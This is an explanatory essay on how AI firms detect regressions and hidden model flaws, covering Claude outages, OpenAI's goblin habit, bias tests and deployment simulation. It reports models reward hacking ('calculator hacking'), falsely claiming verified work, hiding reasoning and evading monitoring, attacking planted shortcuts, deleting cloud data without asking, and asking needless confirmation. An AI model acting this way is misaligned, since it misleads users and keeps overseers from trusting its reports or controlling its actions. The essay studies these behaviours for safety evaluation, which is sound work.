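Few people complained about the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025. Users of Claude complained loudly when it got worse in August 2025 and again in March 2026, but Anthropic took weeks to work out what was wrong. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins unusually often in November 2025, and OpenAI got its first real clue to the cause about four months later.

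Both companies had early evidence of these problems, but it was hard to distinguish from the complaints a popular chatbot gets and the odd answers it gives every day.

### Three faults in running Claude

In August 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse without changing any model's weights. They were in the software that runs the models and shares out requests among servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), written by Sam McAllister, gives their history. (Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are models in the Claude family.)

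| Fault | Began | Main fix | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Servers corrupted the text | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Software dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Badly chosen words |

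The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer texts. At first, these servers received about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the company balanced work between servers, and the share rose. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

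People who asked on a forum whether Claude had got worse could get conflicting but honest answers, because the routing fault affected users unevenly. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people got one bad answer after another while their colleagues noticed nothing. Among customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted.

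The dropped words were the hardest fault to reproduce. The bug was in the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips, and a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it by accident. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. The bug then came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, so when a user posted a bad answer, others who tried the same prompt might not get it.

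Anthropic had received complaints since early August but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late that month. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), begins in the first week of September. Detection therefore took about four weeks for the misrouted requests and one to two weeks for the other two faults. Thai characters in an English answer are much easier to report than slightly worse code, which may explain some of the difference. But the later faults were also caught sooner because they began just before the surge in complaints that led Anthropic to investigate.

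### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In a test of whether it can write a working program, Claude may write a faulty line, see the error message and correct it. It still passes, but a programmer with the same task would have waited longer and might have stopped to find out what went wrong. The company also did not run quality tests continuously on its live systems, where requests were being misrouted.

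Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback. The limits are good for people who discuss private matters with Claude, but they often kept engineers from examining the answers people were complaining about.

Staff also had no established way to connect complaints with recent server changes. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately suspected it because it was routine. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that users speculated the company was throttling Claude or had quietly switched models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. The wrong guess may have made the complaints less persuasive, since engineers who knew they weren't throttling Claude had reason to doubt users who said they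 were.

### How many complaints make a signal?

A small fault can stay hidden even when people report it. Suppose a company receives an average of 400 complaints a day. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number usually varies, is 20, the company will receive between 360 and 440 complaints on about 95% of days.

A serious fault that adds 50 complaints a day raises the daily total to about 450. This is 2.5 standard deviations above average, which happens by chance on fewer than one day in 100, so staff should notice at once. A milder fault that adds five a day raises the total to about 405, which is within the normal daily variation.

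To find the milder fault, staff have to add up complaints over many days. After *n* days there are 5*n* extra complaints, while the standard deviation of the running total is 20√*n*. The extra complaints slowly begin to stand out from random variation because *n* grows faster than its square root.

| Days | Extra complaints | Standard deviation of the total | Extra, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
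| 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| 64 | 320 | 160 | 2 |

The extra complaints take 64 days to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, the actual total has only about a 50% chance of being over the threshold, because random variation can push it either way. A fault that grows gradually, adding 0.1 complaints on the first day, 0.2 on the second and so on, takes 86 days to reach the threshold.

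In practice, a fault is harder to detect than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that staff know the normal level of complaints exactly, but a 1.25% increase in users would also produce five extra complaints a day. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*), so its complaints would probably have increased without any fault. People also imitate one another's complaints, which makes the daily number vary more. If the standard deviation were 40, the steady fault would take 256 days to reach the threshold.

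Sorting the complaints by symptom helps a lot. If all five extra complaints mention Thai characters, which nobody normally mentions, staff can see the fault on the first day. But if people write only that Claude feels worse, staff can't tell their complaints apart from the other 400.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

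| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Limit on the length of text | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The effort setting determines how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. At "high", it occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests before release showed that "medium" was much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the program. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default. It had known about the decline but misjudged how much people would mind.

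A bug caused the loss of reasoning. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm its cause.

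Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, so the company added a line to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the previous version, and Anthropic removed the limit.

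Each change affected different people. On 1 April, for example, shallow reasoning affected users who had kept the default effort setting, and forgetfulness affected those who returned after a long break, so some users had both problems and others had neither. The symptoms also changed over time, from shallow reasoning to forgetfulness and, after a gap of six days, to worse code from an overly terse model. No single cause fitted all the complaints, so together they looked like a general decline.

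Anthropic's dates do not fully match the complaints. By its account, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, but Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) still described widespread complaints on 16 April. Some users may have been running an older version of the program or describing earlier problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found the instructions about length still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

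Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but users saw little sign of this. When Axios asked about the complaints, the company pointed to a 6 March post explaining how to change the effort setting. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong, and that some customers felt "gaslit". The company denied that it had lacked transparency. Its early answer was accurate about the effort setting but didn't explain the other problems, and a known cause can easily seem to account for every complaint.

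### Measuring the decline from outside

Some users tried to prove the decline with numbers. In one widely shared comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to tenth place on the BridgeBench test. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Claude Code had got worse that spring, but this comparison was poor evidence of it.

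Detecting a small decline takes many test tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an independent tracker that runs a set of coding tasks every day. To be statistically significant, a change in the pass rate must be about 13.8 percentage points with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350, and 2.3 with 1,400. By interpolation, detecting a three-point drop would take roughly 850 tasks, or 17 days at 50 tasks a day. The length limit lasted four days, so if it lowered the pass rate by about three points, this tracker would very probably have missed it.

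Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of her session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation does not confirm all her claims, but it is consistent with the symptoms she reported. Her analysis is better evidence of this kind of fault than a pass rate, because it shows how Claude worked as well as whether it succeeded.

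Estimates of the size of the decline varied widely. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy's figure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks in one team's work, while Anthropic's 3% was the effect of one prompt change on one evaluation, so both could be accurate.

Axios also mentions the theory that users had got used to Claude and begun to notice its mistakes. This probably happens with every popular model, and it is one reason a company may dismiss such complaints. But Claude also had a bug that erased its reasoning, which habituation cannot explain. Habituation adds false complaints to the true ones, and a company cannot tell them apart by their tone.

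### The goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The habit spread for months, even though a word such as "goblin" should be easier to track than a vague sense of decline. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the habit developed and why it kept spreading.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

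A chatbot's use of a word can rise by 175% without any one person noticing. Suppose "goblin" appeared in one answer in 10,000 before the rise. Somebody who reads 20 answers a day would see it about once every 16 months before the rise and once every six months afterwards. But a program that counts words in a million answers would find 275 goblins instead of 100, and chance would usually move the count by only about 10. OpenAI could measure the habit as soon as somebody asked, so most of the delay came from OpenAI deciding that the result was unimportant.

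That decision was understandable. In the simple model of public reports, almost everyone can recognise a goblin, but few have reason to complain about one. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the others. OpenAI then compared answers from the model's training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words.

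This did not explain the goblins in other answers, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy personality. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. A habit that training rewards in one setting can spread to others. It can also feed on itself, because developers reuse models' answers as examples in later training. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

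OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 began using creature words less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. A gradual fault can therefore continue after staff find it, because the next model may already have learned it.

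The goblin case caused no serious harm, but it is worrying because a reward could spread a less noticeable habit, such as overconfidence, in the same way, and counting words would not reveal it as clearly.

### Do the remedies work?

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters before new software goes live. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations and apparently lacked unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

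Half a year later, Anthropic's checks missed the Claude Code faults. The 2025 remedies were aimed at the systems that run the models, and the new faults were in Claude Code itself, so the miss does not show that those remedies failed. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it could immediately confirm those systems were unaffected, which is a modest sign of progress because ruling them out had been impossible in 2025.

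In 2026 Anthropic promised to run a wide set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the public version. For changes that might make Claude less intelligent, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. The wider evaluations have the strongest evidence of these measures, because they revealed the 3% drop after weeks of narrower testing had found nothing. Anthropic also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty code that had caused Claude to lose its reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Engineers had already located this one bug, so the test provides little evidence of how many unknown bugs the reviewer would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

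Gradual rollout limits the damage but can make a small fault harder to detect. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives a change to 10% of its users. These users normally send 40 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 6.3, and the milder fault adds only 0.5 a day. The excess complaints would take 640 days to reach two standard deviations, instead of 64 with a full release. The serious fault would reach that threshold in about a week. A two-week soak period would therefore catch the serious fault but miss the mild one, unless the company measured something more sensitive than complaints.

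OpenAI tried to get more useful information from user complaints. In autumn 2025, users said that Codex was getting worse, although OpenAI's own use and main measurements showed no immediate sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and assigned a team to test possible causes one by one. The team found several small faults but no single large one. The small faults included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so the better reports probably helped to find a fault that overall measurements would have missed.

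The search was not exhaustive. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traces another Codex fault to a security change that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025, 30 days before the company published its findings. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

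## Which flaws cannot be seen in a single conversation, and what can find them?

People who complained about Claude or Codex could see that some answers were bad. Other flaws give users no sign that anything is wrong. A chatbot may encourage men slightly more often than women, imply that it searched the web when it only did a calculation, or give dangerous help once in a million conversations, and nearly everyone who uses it will still see reasonable answers.

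Finding such flaws requires many comparable answers, a record of what the model actually did, or a huge number of trials. A single user rarely has any of these, but OpenAI has most of them. In 2026 it published a detailed account of how well it could use them to predict a model's behaviour before release.

### Unequal treatment of groups

Stereotyping by image generators was an early example of a flaw that a single output cannot reveal. A hundred pictures of engineers with no women among them would show the bias, but one picture of a male engineer would not. By contrast, one picture of an implausible Founding Father was enough to reveal Gemini's overcorrection.

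Prejudice about dialect is harder to notice. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, and asked about the writers. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict those writers or sentence them to death. The models described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them directly, so a user who asked a chatbot for its views would have been reassured.

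To see how many answers a comparison needs, suppose equally qualified men and women ask a chatbot whether to apply for a promotion, and it encourages 42% of the men and 36% of the women.

| People in each group | Men encouraged | Women encouraged | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 420 | 360 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 8.7 |

With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large almost 40% of the time. That falls to less than 1% with 1,000 people in each group.

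Comparing answers with a friend is almost useless for detecting this bias. If one man and one woman ask, there is a 27% chance that the chatbot encourages only the man (0.42 × 0.64) and a 21% chance that it encourages only the woman (0.36 × 0.58). People could collect plenty of real screenshots that seem to show the chatbot favours women, even though it favours men.

Developers can run the comparison themselves. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated user gives a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes.

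The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten. The Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which reason in text before they answer, scored 0.0128 and 0.00997. These scores suggest a harmful difference in roughly one ordinary answer in 100. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the next version did about as well or slightly better.

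No user could notice a difference that small, but on a service that gives 100 million answers a day, it would affect about a million of them. The estimate is rough because it depends on the division by ten. The test compares only men's and women's names, so it would not have found the prejudice about dialect. It could also miss a stereotype that a newer model has learned, because it uses prompts that were difficult for an older one.

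### False accounts of what the model did

GPT-5.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the tool, apparently including just typing in a sum.

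Such a model might correctly calculate a user's monthly mortgage payment but give the false impression that it had looked something up, such as current interest rates. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this flaw, so somebody has to look at what the model typed into the browser.

OpenAI counts calculator hacking as deception, meaning that an answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Other examples include inventing citations, claiming to be working in the background, and sounding more confident than the reasoning justifies. The table shows how often two models gave such answers in real conversations and in tests.

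| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions about a missing picture, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing picture, looser format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Questions that need a search, with a broken browser | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

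The first row comes from conversations in A/B tests before release. OpenAI used programs to compare the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, with its answer. GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive 7.7% of the time. Many of these cases were probably minor, but users could not have counted them because they don't see the full chain of thought.

In most of the other tests, staff set up the task so that they already knew the truth. For example, if they removed the picture, a model that described it must have made up the description.

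GPT-5.2 Thinking looked far less honest than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, in a test that asked about missing pictures. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, which left no room to point out that the picture was missing. With a looser format, the model still did worse than GPT-5.1, but by much less. In ordinary use, the same release looked far more honest. Both results can be right, since few people ask about a picture they have not attached.

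False accounts matter more when people give a model long pieces of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes an example from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model. Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although its reasoning showed that this was untrue. Sol found that the script had simply been given the known answer after somebody challenged the claim, which a reader who trusted the draft would have had no reason to do.

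Reading the chain of thought may become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning showed. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Astra also misrepresented its work less often in OpenAI's tests, but a drop in deceptive answers is weaker evidence of greater honesty if the model's reasoning also reveals less.

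### What zero failures can prove

If testers hold 1,500 conversations with a new model and it never does anything dangerous, they still can't conclude that it never will. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* conversations with no failures, the rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 1 in 500 for 1,500 conversations.

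For 1,500 conversations, 3/*n* is 0.2%, or one in 500. A model that had no failures in this test could still fail 200,000 times a day on a service that gives 100 million answers a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the testers would need about three million conversations without a failure.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same rule in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

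The rule assumes the conversations are independent. If testers write 15 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have much less evidence than 1,500 separate conversations would give. The rule also assumes the test resembles real use. Astra made no attack on shortcuts that OpenAI had planted in very hard hacking exercises, whereas Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. More exercises of the same kind would lower 3/*n* for those exercises, but would provide little evidence of how Astra behaves when somebody asks it to tidy a shared folder.

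Finally, the rule assumes that testers recognise every failure they see. When there are hundreds of thousands of conversations, a program has to read them, and it may overlook a single strange answer. OpenAI's researchers allowed for this when they searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds to find.

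For 700,000 conversations, these assumptions raise the threshold from 3/*n*, or about one in 233,000, to about one in 35,000, a rate at which the researchers would expect 20 cases. They could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than that.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation gets its large number of trials from conversations that people have already had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

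1. Staff draw a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated search looks through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, which acts as a grader, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
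5. If OpenAI releases the model, staff repeat the count on real conversations with it and compare the result with the forecast.

The prompts come from real users, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. The model is also less likely to recognise a test, which matters because a model that does may behave better than it would with a user. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

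The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, so the sample could underrepresent some of the conversations that matter most.

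The graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or the encouragement of delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. Ordinary flattery was not on the list, so only the search for new behaviour could have flagged it.

The method would miss unequal treatment, because the grader judges one answer at a time. In principle, staff could replay each conversation twice with only the user's name changed and compare the two answers.

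### How good were the forecasts?

A developer mainly wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. To predict this, the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel out. Suppose the true rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000 answers, but each simulation finds only half the cases. The simulated rate will still rise, from 10 to 15, whereas comparing the simulated 15 with the old model's real rate of 20 would wrongly predict a fall.

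Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

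The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of these were about extremist content, where the difficult prompts had recorded a rate of zero for every model and so could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead is smaller: it was right in nine cases out of ten, and the difficult prompts were right in seven. But always recording zero for extremist content is a real weakness of the difficult prompts, and the simulation avoided it.

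Forecasts of the exact rate were more uneven. The table shows some of those for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
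| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because false statements about tools tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The simulation failed seriously on the last forecast, predicting that calculator hacking would almost disappear when it actually more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

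Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can find new flaws. When the researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, their automated search flagged the behaviour, so they conclude that it would have surfaced before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common flaw that they already knew about.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The rates in the replays differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays used different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. The remaining error came from changes in what people asked.

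The simulation method was also compared with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made the simple forecast hard to improve on.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11 cases, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. The better argument for the simulation is that a forecast of no change can never provide a warning. A developer could reasonably accept some errors on stable behaviours in return for a warning that false statements about tools were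 about to triple.

The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. They report that they later found and corrected two errors that had favoured their method.

These forecasts also show that reassuring language can hide a change. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that its early estimates made "very significant increases" in misbehaviour unlikely. Calculator hacking and false statements about tools then more than tripled. Whether this contradicts OpenAI depends on what it meant by "significant", since calculator hacking still affected only about one answer in 2,800.

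### What a replay leaves out

The simulation replays a conversation and has the new model write only the next answer. The old model wrote all the earlier answers, so a replay cannot show how a person would change after a month with a new model that slowly draws people into dependence or delusion, as GPT-4o's milder flattery may have done. The researchers also tried simulating several turns. This did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were counting misbehaviour in single answers.

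Replays also cannot reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and none about 37% of the time. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could replay more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations, but only when people discuss dangerous chemicals, a topic that comes up in one conversation in 1,000. Within that group, the rate is one in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 of those conversations would produce about ten failures, and staff could divide the rate by 1,000 to estimate the overall rate. They can do this only if they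 already know which kinds of conversation are risky.

Tasks that use tools are also difficult to test. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI cannot safely let an untested model act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. A third model then had to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

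OpenAI has used this method on its own employees' coding tasks. In July 2026, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would do seriously unwanted things, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company found increases of a similar size. In September, a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol. These results may not apply to customers, who use the models differently.

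OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecast of GPT-5.5's behaviour with what happened, because it had changed its simulation too much since making the forecast. The GPT-5.6 card reports no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol. OpenAI has improved the simulation since it underestimated this behaviour in GPT-5.4, but only counting cases in Sol's real conversations can show whether the improvement was enough.

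### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers, who cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and users who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the final answer in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures.

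The public conversations set off calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were two to three years old, about two-thirds contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

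That is good enough to notice a large problem but not to settle a close comparison. Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Grading without the chain of thought, as an outsider would usually have to, made the average forecast only slightly worse but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a grader who sees only a confident answer cannot tell that the model was uncertain.

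Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and needed its private data to check their forecasts, so the test is not an outside replication. They also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. For the 11 models on both lists, their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured OpenAI's models. But Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly measure general quality and give little information about rare, dangerous behaviour.

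Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them inside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that the company had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

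Such evaluators could examine records that users never see, like what a model typed into its browser. If they can also see counts from real conversations, they could check a company's forecasts after each release, including those for Sol. How much the public learns will depend on the agreed scope and how much the companies redact.
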